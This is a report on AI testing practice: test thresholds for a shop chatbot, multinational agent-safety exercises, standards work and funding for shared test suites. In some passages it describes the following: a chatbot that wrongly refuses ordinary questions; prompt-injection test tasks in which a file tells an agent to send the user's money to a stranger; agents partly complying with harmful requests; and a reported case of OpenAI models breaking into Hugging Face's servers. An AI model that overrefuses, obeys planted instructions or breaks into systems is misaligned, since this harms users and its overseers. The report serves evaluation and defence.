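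| Accuracy | Claim-by-claim scoring | 400 questions, 100 of them about refunds | At most 9 wrong answers and no invented refund terms | 8 wrong, including 1 invented refund term |
| Harmful content | 900 AILuminate prompts in Moonshot | None | At least 95% safe and no failures on self-harm or violent crime | 897 safe, 3 with unqualified financial advice |
| Data leakage | 10 attack patterns | 30 requests for fake customers' details | No leaks | No leaks in 300 attempts |
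| Wrongful refusal | Counting refusals | 200 ordinary questions | At most 10 refusals | 22 refusals |

An audit found errors in 4 percent of the shop staff's replies, and the shop wants to be 95 percent confident that the chatbot does better. It therefore allows the chatbot at most nine wrong answers in 400. With nine, the upper confidence bound on the chatbot's error rate is just under 4 percent, while with ten it would be about 4.2 percent.

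The chatbot fails, even though its overall accuracy is good enough, because it told a customer that they had 60 days to return a product when the limit is 30. The shop checks the search component and finds that it returned a page for business customers, who do get 60 days. The shop then labels each page by customer type and restricts each search to pages that apply to the customer asking.

Most of the wrongful refusals come from a filter that blocks violent words, so it rejects questions like "Which camera shoots best in the dark?" After correcting the word list, the shop has to repeat the harmful-content test, because a looser filter could also let dangerous requests through.

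The leakage result is weaker than it looks because the ten versions of each request may not be independent tests. If they nearly always succeed or fail together, the shop has run closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the upper limit on the leakage rate is about 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The shop therefore changes the order database to release only the logged-in customer's records. The model then never receives another customer's details, and programmers can check the rule with ordinary software tests.

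For the second round, the shop writes new questions because it used the old ones to guide its repairs. It writes 400 in the same mix as before and adds 200 about refunds, making 300 refund questions in total. The chatbot answers 7 of the 400 wrongly, invents no refund terms when answering the 300 refund questions, and wrongly refuses 6 of 200 new ordinary questions. It also stays within the other limits.

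But after 300 refund questions without an invented term, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 50 invented terms a month. The shop displays the exact policy text under every answer about refunds rather than run tens of thousands more tests. It then releases the chatbot, keeps staff available for disputes, and has someone read 100 conversations a week. It will test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search.

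If the shop later lets the chatbot pay refunds, it will have to test the chatbot's actions as well as its answers. IMDA released a separate guide for agents in October 2026. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes the guide as a four-step process. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the guide covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

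### How sound tests get misused

The shop could truthfully advertise that its chatbot gave safe responses to 99.7 percent of a respected benchmark's prompts. A customer might take this as evidence that the chatbot's answers are accurate, but the chatbot also invented a refund term in the same round of testing. A buyer who sees a safety score should ask whether any of the test questions concerned the product's intended use, and who wrote the reference answers.

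Limits set after the results are known are harder to spot, and only a dated record of the original limit would reveal them. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A chatbot with a true error rate of 4 percent would stay within the limit of nine errors about once in 25 tries. If the shop ran five fresh sets of questions and reported only the best result, the chatbot would pass nearly one time in five. The report should therefore include every attempt.

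Model judges can also miss failures. IMDA warns that they can be inconsistent between runs and may favour longer answers. If the chatbot gives 20 wrong answers to 400 questions but the judge flags only 8, the chatbot appears to meet the limit of nine, although its real error rate is 5 percent.

People who check only the eight flagged answers will agree with the judge every time and may conclude that it is reliable. They also need to read some of the 392 answers it passed. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 12 missed errors about 97 percent of the time. If they find one, they should correct the judge's instructions and test the judge again on answers they didn't use to make the correction.

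## Coordinating tests and formats across organisations and countries

The electronics shop could choose its own questions and limits because nobody else had to use its results. Organisations that want to compare or exchange results must first agree on some of these choices.

In late 2024, the AI institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks, and their experts met every week. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test that includes questions the text can't answer.

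| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

The first GSM8K gap, of up to 6.5 points, came from unintended differences in how the teams ran the test. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on reply length and extracted the final answer in different ways. A model that writes out its working can reach the limit before it gets to the answer. After debugging, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, about two standard errors if the runs were independent. This could be chance, but the British team had also used different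 solved examples in its prompt.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, which produced the 9.4-point gap on SQuAD 2.0. Each score is accurate for the prompt used, so none needed correcting.

### What has to match

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar distinction in guidance it published in July 2026. Evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but whether they also need the same prompts and settings depends on the question they are asking. To measure each model's best performance, they may need a different prompt for each.

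| Subject | Has to match | Can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Name, version and the items used | Which other tests each organisation runs |
| Scoring | Answer key, grader, treatment of crashed items | Extra measures that one organisation wants |
| Prompts and settings | The fields that record them | The values, if the aim is each model's best performance |
| Software | The format of the exported results | The harness |
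| Changes | Who approves a new version and how users hear of it | How each organisation finds and reports faults |
| Acceptable risk | Nothing | Each organisation's limits |

Someone also needs the final say over the test. Suppose a laboratory finds six wrong answers in a shared answer key of 200 and quietly corrects its own copy. A model that answers those six questions correctly will score three percentage points higher there than at a partner laboratory, on a test with the same name. If one maintainer decides on corrections and issues a new version, both laboratories can see that their scores aren't comparable and rescore their stored answers with the new key, without running the model again.

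The Network recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0, in which the first part changes when the test's design changes significantly and the last part changes for a bug fix. But correcting the key is a bug fix that moves scores by three points. Partners should therefore also agree to raise the first number for any change that could affect scores, as Inspect Evals already does. The old version should stay available, and the maintainer should list the results that the fault affected. Every Eval Ever links a correction to the original record without overwriting it, which would work for tests too.

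### Who should keep the agreement

Five kinds of organisation already keep shared tests, formats or standards. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Host | Example | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AISI, which created Inspect | High | From companies, but not from ministers | A public mandate in one country | Depends on the government's priorities |
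| Standards body | CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations | Low | Depends on who can afford to take part | High, with recognition in law | High |
| Industry consortium | MLCommons, which runs AILuminate | Fairly high | Members may have a stake in the scores | High among members | Lasts while members pay |
| Open-source foundation | Eclipse Foundation, which hosts PanEval | Fairly high | No single company in control | Open to all, but with no legal mandate | Fairly high, if maintainers stay |
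| Informal research coalition | EvalEval Coalition, which runs Every Eval Ever | High | Depends on who employs the researchers | Comes from use | Low without lasting funds |

Eclipse PanEval is a useful example of one organisation building on another's platform for testing models. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* announced the European platform in 2026. It builds on the design of FlagEval, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started, but has its own code. It is meant to measure safety, bias and robustness as well as accuracy, and to suit European languages and rules. The foundation manages the project's trademarks and technical assets, and companies, universities and individual developers can contribute.

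Separate code prevents a political or technical dispute with the Beijing team from stopping the European project. But the two platforms may diverge and give the same model different scores, as happened to LLaMA on MMLU. The teams could catch such differences by regularly running the same small set of items on both platforms and comparing the answers.

The foundation also presents PanEval as helping developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It may well help them produce evidence, but using it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following an official European standard.

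Government institutes can move quickly because they employ their own engineers, but a change of policy can redirect them. Since 2024, the US and British institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, and so has the international network they belong to. Their testing work has continued, but a company planning to rely on a government's test suite for ten years should check that it could maintain a copy itself.

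A shared resource can change hosts over time. A coalition can draft a format in months, a foundation can take it over once enough people depend on it, and a standards body can adopt the parts that have stopped changing.

### What the government institutes agreed

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They met in San Diego in late 2025 and published their conclusions the following February, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

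The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and choose settings that fit the test's purpose, such as measuring best-case performance or ordinary use. Even an evaluator with little money should check for serious faults, for example by reading transcripts. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates and explain the main findings in words a non-specialist can follow. The members also want evaluators to consider different languages and cultures.

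Few evaluators would object to any of this, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The five questions that the members left open are harder:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack time and money?
- What information should they share?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models?

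A fixed template makes reports easy to compare, but a test of hacking skill and a test of bias in hiring need different fields. The members thought templates could be useful but did not agree on how much each evaluator may change them. One possible compromise is to require a few fields in every report, such as the model, test version, settings, score and uncertainty, and add optional fields for each kind of test.

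UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the replies that three members had published to some of the open questions by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. The Canadian guidance, from ISED, favours sharing as much as possible about an evaluation's aims and methods, with exceptions such as test data on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards.

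On the question of priorities, the French institute advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's reply dealt with testing whole systems. None of the three replies settles how flexible a template should be.

The July guidance is much more specific than the February statement but covers less. It deals with running existing automated tests on models. It does not cover building tests, interpreting their results, red-teaming, or studies of how much a model helps its users. It refers readers elsewhere for more detail on agents, which the Network plans to focus on next.

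Two evaluators could follow its advice on tuning and still get different results. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on items they don't use for the final score. The suggested starting point is two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final run. With 200 items, the final run would have only 40 to 60. At a score of 70 percent, the standard error would be 5.9 to 7.2 points, compared with 3.2 for all 200.

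Two institutes that each drew 50 final items at random from the same 200 would share only about 12. The guidance calls for evaluators to document how they divided the items, but institutes that want comparable scores should also use the same division. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and states that a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

### Testing agents in nine languages

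The Network's third joint exercise shows how hard it is to run one test in several countries. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests of AI agents, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on hacking. Nine members took part. The US did not, although the hacking tests used code its institute wrote.

For the first set, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind left out important details, so a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

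The tools were simulated. Two other models judged each agent's actions, and people who knew the language also labelled them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of the larger agent, by language | 33–57%, mean 46% |
| Pass rate of the smaller agent, by language | 14–35%, mean 23% |
| Disagreement between the first judge model and people | 15–36% |
| Disagreement between the second judge model and people | 23–41% |

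A pass rate of 23 percent reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, so the agent didn't necessarily do harm in the other 77 percent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on the tasks with missing details, if it couldn't operate a tool. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution. A more skilful agent could therefore score higher without being any more careful.

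The institutes ran each task once per agent and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 percent, the standard error is 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. Chance probably does not explain the whole 24-point range in the larger agent's results, but several faults in the test could have contributed to it.

Translation was one difficulty. The institutes had to translate the code of about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail even if the agent had understood the request.

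The people labelling the results also disagreed about whether it was harmful to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some readily marked unclear cases as "not applicable", while others forced a pass or a fail. This difference alone can change the pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks. If one labeller passes eight tasks that another would have marked "not applicable", their pass rates differ by five points for the same behaviour.

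The judge models were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin. In some cases an agent had started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judge models passed it because the agent hadn't finished. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that judge models can't yet reliably replace people for this work.

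In the hacking tests, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two other models on 40 difficult tasks and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They began with identical settings, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier tasks by about 39 percent but had little effect on the other model's score.

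The second model's stability probably came from two further settings that excluded unlikely words, whereas the first model's setup allowed nearly all of them. If a record gave only the temperature, the models would appear to have run under the same conditions.

The tests also had faults. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Capable agents could have worked around many of these, so Seah and colleagues recommend checking that success is possible on every task before counting the failures. When several countries use the same test, its faults affect all their results, so agreement between their scores won't reveal those faults.

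### Procedures, formats and formal standards

A procedure standard sets out how to plan, carry out and document work, while a data format determines where each fact about that work goes in a file. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure and still be unable to read each other's files without reworking them by hand. If they shared a format, they could read each other's files even if the tests were bad. Every Eval Ever is a data format, whereas nearly all the formal work on AI testing concerns procedures.

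ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, develop AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on its drafts. Much of the testing work is in the 42119 series of technical specifications. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or the members aren't ready for a full international standard.

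| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Early stage, March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text | Working group draft, June 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
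| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations | Initial public draft, July 2026 |

ISO (2025) describes part 2 as a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with a system and choose their methods accordingly. This helps a hospital plan its tests but doesn't supply any questions about appointments. Agreement can also be slow, as with part 3. Its final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO registered a second version in February 2026 and still listed it as a draft in August (ISO, 2026). ISO intends part 7 to cover how to plan and carry out red-teaming and is basing part 8 partly on it, so a delay to part 7 could hold up part 8.

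European standards can carry more legal weight. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act. If the standard passes and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

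CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. The standard sets out how providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, should organise responsibilities, documents and controls over a system's life. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission published its decision. It doesn't set a benchmark or a pass mark, so two companies can follow it and still test their hiring software in different ways.

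The other European standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. An undated factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the amended Act will take full effect in 2028, which gives the committee some time.

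NIST publishes voluntary guidance. The Network based much of its own guidance on NIST's AI 800-2, even though the version it linked to in July 2026 was an initial public draft. Such guidance can influence practice years before a formal standard exists, but a later draft may change advice that others have already copied.

### Standards that come too early

Critics of early standards worry that a committee will make a poor method hard to replace, and the 2024 pilot gives them some support. The three institutes used GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 even though they knew both were probably saturated, because they only wanted to practise working together. If a standard had required those two benchmarks, companies would have had to keep running tests that no longer distinguished between good models.

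Supporters can reply that a standard can require a version number, a record of the settings and an uncertainty estimate without naming a benchmark. These requirements will remain useful when the tests change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, favours advancing evaluation science, good practice and tools alongside longer-term standards.

This answers the objection for formats and broad procedures, but less convincingly for a detailed test method that gains legal recognition, because companies will build their products around that method and the Commission will have to review any replacement. A committee that needs to include such a method could put it in a separate annex with an expiry date.

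### Large firms at the table

Standards committees depend on experts whose employers can spare them for years of meetings. A large AI developer can spare staff more easily than a hospital or a patients' group, and it has a stake in the result. Small technical choices can favour one product over another. In the joint hacking tests, for example, a different default temperature could have lowered one model's score considerably without changing the other's.

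Developers also know things the committee needs, such as which settings their models use, so excluding them would make the tests worse. The usual answer is to balance their influence by including other groups. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports, for instance, that the European Trade Union Confederation took part in a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen. Slides from the Council of the EU defend the time it takes to include different views, and note that many of the committee's experts are new to drafting standards. Newcomers may bring new interests, but experienced delegates can outmanoeuvre them more easily.

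Outsiders can judge the balance only if they know who took part. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions, and one complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). At a minimum, a host should publish its members' employers, the comments on each draft and the reasons for rejecting any of them.

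Price can also limit who takes part. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of part 2, which is trivial for a large developer but discouraging for a volunteer who wants to check whether a test follows it. Anyone can read Every Eval Ever's schema for free.

### Languages and harms that nobody tested

A test written in a few rich countries can miss how people elsewhere use AI and how it harms them. The Network's only African member is Kenya, and it has no members from Latin America or South Asia. China isn't a member either, but it has links to European work. PanEval draws on a Beijing project, and CEN-CENELEC reported that the chair of JTC 21 spoke at a forum on AI standards in Shanghai in July 2026.

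The joint tests have covered more languages than might be expected from the membership. The second exercise, in early 2025, used ten languages and five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. Although India and Iran did not take part, the third exercise included Hindi, Telugu and Farsi because members' institutes had people who could work in those languages.

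However, translating a test doesn't make it cover local harms. A translator in another country can put a task about fraud into good Telugu without knowing which frauds are common in Hyderabad. Of the 156 tasks in each language, the Kenyan institute wrote ten for the exercise, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from public benchmarks.

Automatic grading may also be least reliable in the languages where a country has the fewest people to check it. The judge models' grades differed most from human grades in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Using human reviewers only in English would save money but leave out the languages where the judge models need more checking.

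Local testers can find problems that translated tests would miss. In late 2024, Singapore's IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. The organisers planned to turn the findings into benchmarks. A shared suite could also draw on local knowledge by reserving part of each language's test for items that local people write, and reporting that part separately. Those scores wouldn't be comparable across languages, but each country could learn something about its own risks from them.

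### Signs that coordination is working

A better measure of an agreement's adoption is how many organisations use it in their own work without having helped write it. The number of endorsements is easy to count but not very informative. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presented the Network's guidance to Australian readers, but this was only a weak sign of adoption because Australia had helped write the guidance. The use of the American institute's code in a British, European and Australian test was stronger evidence, since the testers found it worth using for their own work.

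Partners can run a trial exchange to test whether results can move between organisations without rework. Suppose one laboratory sends 50 records with item-level data to another. The second laboratory's software opens 46 of them and reproduces the reported score for 38. The exchange has worked for 76 percent of the records, and the staff time spent on the other 12 shows how much extra work the remaining differences cause. Partners should repeat the trial after each change to the format.

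They should also keep a public list of disagreements, recording when each one was noticed, what caused it and what they did about it. The GSM8K gap would be listed as resolved, because the teams found the cause and corrected the score. The joint hacking tests would add an open entry, because Seah and colleagues and UK AISI's shorter account disagree about which of the two models did worse at higher temperatures. One of them has presumably swapped the labels, and a reader choosing settings for either model needs to know which account is right.

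## Paying for shared testing resources

The government institutes that debugged GSM8K together already employed engineers, but most shared tests start without paid staff. Their funders have to pay for much more than writing the questions.

| Cost | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | Questions, answer keys and scoring code | New subjects and languages, replacing leaked questions |
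| Expert labour | Doctors, lawyers or security specialists who write and check answers | Specialised subjects, answers that software can't grade |
| Computing | Running the models under test and the model judges | Agents, long tasks, repeated runs |
| Secure hosting | Keeping test items and model weights private | Dangerous or confidential material |
| Maintenance | Repairs, software updates and new versions | The number of tests and their age |
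| User support | Documentation, training and answers to questions | The number of users |

Computing costs vary widely with the type of test. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate for rerunning their whole database was about $221,000. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens in a single investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI paid for the tokens. Few nonprofits could afford that much, so the company under investigation may be the only available source of money.

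One organisation can pay for secure hosting on behalf of many. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, starting with three image analysis tasks. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on data the developers haven't seen. The developers don't each need a secure site, but NIST has to keep one running for as long as the tests continue.

### When sharing saves work

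Suppose a shared test suite takes F hours to build and each of n users needs a hours to adapt it. Without the suite, each user would spend S hours building a separate test. Sharing saves time overall if

F + na < nS, which means n > F / (S − a).

If a shared suite takes 1,000 hours to build, and each user spends 40 hours adapting it instead of 100 hours building a separate test, sharing saves 60 hours per user. The break-even point is therefore 1,000/60, or 16.7 users. With 17 users, sharing takes 1,680 hours in total and separate tests take 1,700. With 50 users, the totals are 3,000 and 5,000 hours.

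The result depends heavily on how much of the suite each user can keep.

| Hours each user spends on adaptation | Hours saved per user | Users needed for sharing to save time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12 |
| 40 | 60 | 17 |
| 70 | 30 | 34 |
| 95 | 5 | 201 |
| 100 or more | None | No number is enough |

A deployer whose product answers questions about its own contracts may be near the bottom of the table, because it has to write nearly all the questions and reference answers itself. Many pairs in Singapore's pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on a trial, and a shared suite would have saved them only part of that time. Adaptation also takes longer when users distrust the suite. Some users of Inspect Evals rechecked its code, to varying degrees. If each user of a suite spends 30 hours on such checks, adaptation takes 70 hours instead of 40, and the break-even point doubles to 34 users. Good documentation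 and a common result format can reduce adaptation time. IBM Research lists lower evaluation costs among the aims of Every Eval Ever.

Download counts are a poor guide to n because the formula should include only users who would otherwise have built a test. A small charity that would not have tested at all spends 40 hours using the suite rather than saving 100, though the test may still be very valuable to it.

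The formula also adds up hours that different people spend. With 50 users, the group saves 2,000 hours, but any one user that built the suite alone would spend more hours than it saved for itself. A suite that would clearly save work overall may therefore still need outside money.

### Why maintenance is harder to fund

Suppose the maintainers spend 300 hours a year on the suite, and each user spends 10 hours a year keeping up with new versions. A user with a separate test would spend 20 hours a year repairing it. Over T years, sharing saves time if

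n > (1,000 + 300T) / (60 + 10T).

The break-even point is then 19 users after one year and 23 after five. A group of 20 would be 100 hours ahead after the first year but 300 hours behind after the fifth, so a funder who looked only at the first year would think the project had succeeded.

Over those five years, the suite takes 2,500 hours of central work, 40 percent of it on construction. A grant that pays only for construction leaves someone else to fund the other 60 percent. Funders like new projects because they have an end date and something to announce, and researchers can publish a paper about a new benchmark. Good maintenance is hard to present in a grant report because its usual result is that nothing goes wrong.

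Open-source software has had this problem for decades. OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic, had one full-time developer when researchers disclosed a severe flaw called Heartbleed in April 2014. The faulty code had been in use for about two years. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that month that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The project also earned money from contracts, but those customers were paying for work they needed themselves. After the flaw became famous, the Linux Foundation and a dozen technology companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects. The companies could have afforded this earlier, but none of them had to pay while the software appeared to work.

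Scientific databases struggle to cover their costs when a long grant ends. The US National Science Foundation funded The Arabidopsis Information Resource, a database of the genes of a small, widely studied plant, from 1999 to 2013. The staff set up a nonprofit and kept the database running by charging universities and companies for subscriptions, but people without a subscription had to wait about a year for new data. The case suggests that subscriptions could support a test suite with loyal users, but they are less likely to work if users can switch to another suite or keep running an old copy.

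AI testing has the same problem. Arcadia Impact expected a shortage of engineering time at Inspect Evals. A funder can avoid part of this problem by setting aside maintenance money in the original grant. If the grant can't run for long enough, the funder should at least ask who will repair the tests afterwards, and which tests will be retired if nobody pays.

### Britain's £11 million

The UK government has funded AI assurance as part of a plan to build an industry around it. When it published its roadmap on 3 September 2025, it counted 524 companies in the British market and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if Britain removed barriers to AI adoption.

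The roadmap identifies four barriers for independent assurance firms:

- **Quality.** Customers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one, and technical standards are still developing.
- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning as well as law, governance and standards.
- **Information access.** Clients withhold information that testers need, or don't know what to provide.
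- **Innovation.** Testing methods have to keep up with more capable AI, but firms have weak market incentives to invest in new ones.

The government considered three ways to improve quality: supporting the certification or registration of individual professionals, the certification of processes such as bias audits, or the accreditation of whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and accrediting firms requires standards that mostly don't exist yet. Auditors will probably be the first specialists to get a certification scheme, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

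To address the innovation barrier, the UK government promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Its press release from the same day, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, said applications would open in the spring.

On 21 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's official contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the contract's value as £10.5 million before VAT (sales tax) and £12.6 million with it, for four years from 1 April 2026. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

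The money for the Centre for AI Measurement is almost certainly part of the £11 million fund, so the two sums should not be added to give £21.5 million. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* and Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) both describe the creation of the centre as part of the fund. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and says it will deliver the fund's objectives. A minister's written answer from March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the fund and the centre side by side as though they were separate, but it doesn't say that the money is separate.

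If the whole contract is paid from the fund, the centre will use about 95 percent of it, leaving £0.5 million. With VAT, the contract price exceeds the entire fund, so the fund's £11 million presumably excludes VAT. No official breakdown confirms this arithmetic.

It is also unclear whether the grant round promised for spring 2026 opened. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a policy database that the OECD updated on 28 July, still says the fund will issue the £11 million and names no recipients. The centre may distribute some of this money. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises information about future funding and support for organisations that want to work with the centre.

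| Part of the package | Promised | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation fund | £11 million, with applications opening in spring 2026 | Most of the money apparently committed to the centre, no recipients of open grants named by July |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Four years of research, support for industry and coordination | Contract began in April, call for evidence closed on 9 October, official launch scheduled for 10 November |
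| Consortium | Code of ethics, skills framework and map of information needs within a year | Launched in June, with the first year running to mid-2027 |

The centre used the call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first, so it was still setting its priorities six months into a 48-month contract. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it is too early to judge the centre's effect on testing. Its published targets include at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The centre could meet both targets without producing a test that anyone else uses, so they won't help much in judging that effect.

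The contract covers new testing tools, research on good practice, support for companies developing assurance products, and knowledge sharing. The published scope doesn't mention maintaining existing test suites. An earlier British programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, also paid for new work, giving four teams a total of more than £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias. It ended in March 2025. The teams' solutions are public, but publishing them doesn't provide money for updates.

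The consortium is meant to help with the other three barriers. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the government launched it in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that BCS chairs the consortium and leads on professional standards, while techUK, a trade association, runs a group that represents industry, and NPL and UK AISI handle innovation and measurement. The map of information needs could be especially useful to testers, because deployers would know before signing a contract whether they have to provide test data, system instructions or only documents.

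DSIT had signed the contract, but by November the official due to give the government's speech at the centre's launch worked for a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A four-year contract gives the centre some protection from such reorganisations, much more than annual grants would.

### Who pays and who can use the result

Other test suites will have to combine several sources of money. The judgements in this table are rough, because the terms of a particular grant or membership can matter more than its type.

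| Source | Who may gain influence over the tests | Who can use them | What could end the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Ministers and officials | Everyone, if the grant requires it | New political priorities |
| Membership fees | The largest members | Members first, sometimes everyone | Members leaving |
| Charges for official tests | The most frequent customers | Developers that can pay | Too few customers |
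| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually everyone | Donors changing their interests |
| Volunteer work | Contributors and their employers | Everyone | Contributors losing interest |
| Levies | Whoever sets the rate | Everyone, if the law requires it | Repeal |

Public grants work well for tests that benefit people who would never pay for them. They vary widely in size. UK AISI's first Challenge Fund had £5 million and offered up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That would fund 25 projects at the maximum amount. A £200,000 grant is enough to write a good benchmark but is unlikely to maintain it for a decade. The Centre for AI Measurement will get about £2.6 million a year, which can support a permanent team.

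Membership fees can provide steadier money, as long as members don't all leave at once. The companies that responded to Heartbleed pledged $100,000 a year each and paid for software that anyone could use. But a member that provides a third of the budget can win an argument about scoring by threatening to leave. Capping each member's share of the budget would reduce this risk.

Charging for official tests makes the people who benefit from a score pay for it. If a suite costs $200,000 a year to maintain and each official test brings in $5,000 after computing costs, the operator needs to sell 40 tests a year. A developer that buys eight provides a fifth of the budget, and the operator may hesitate to adopt a stricter grader that would embarrass that developer. High charges also keep small firms out. The UK government cites a 2021 survey which found that many firms had opted out of Common Criteria,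 a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, because of the cost.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, covers outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for them to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company. These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator could still worry about whether the developer will hire it again next year. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration heard the same concern when it asked the public about AI accountability. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), it favoured more federal support for independent auditors.

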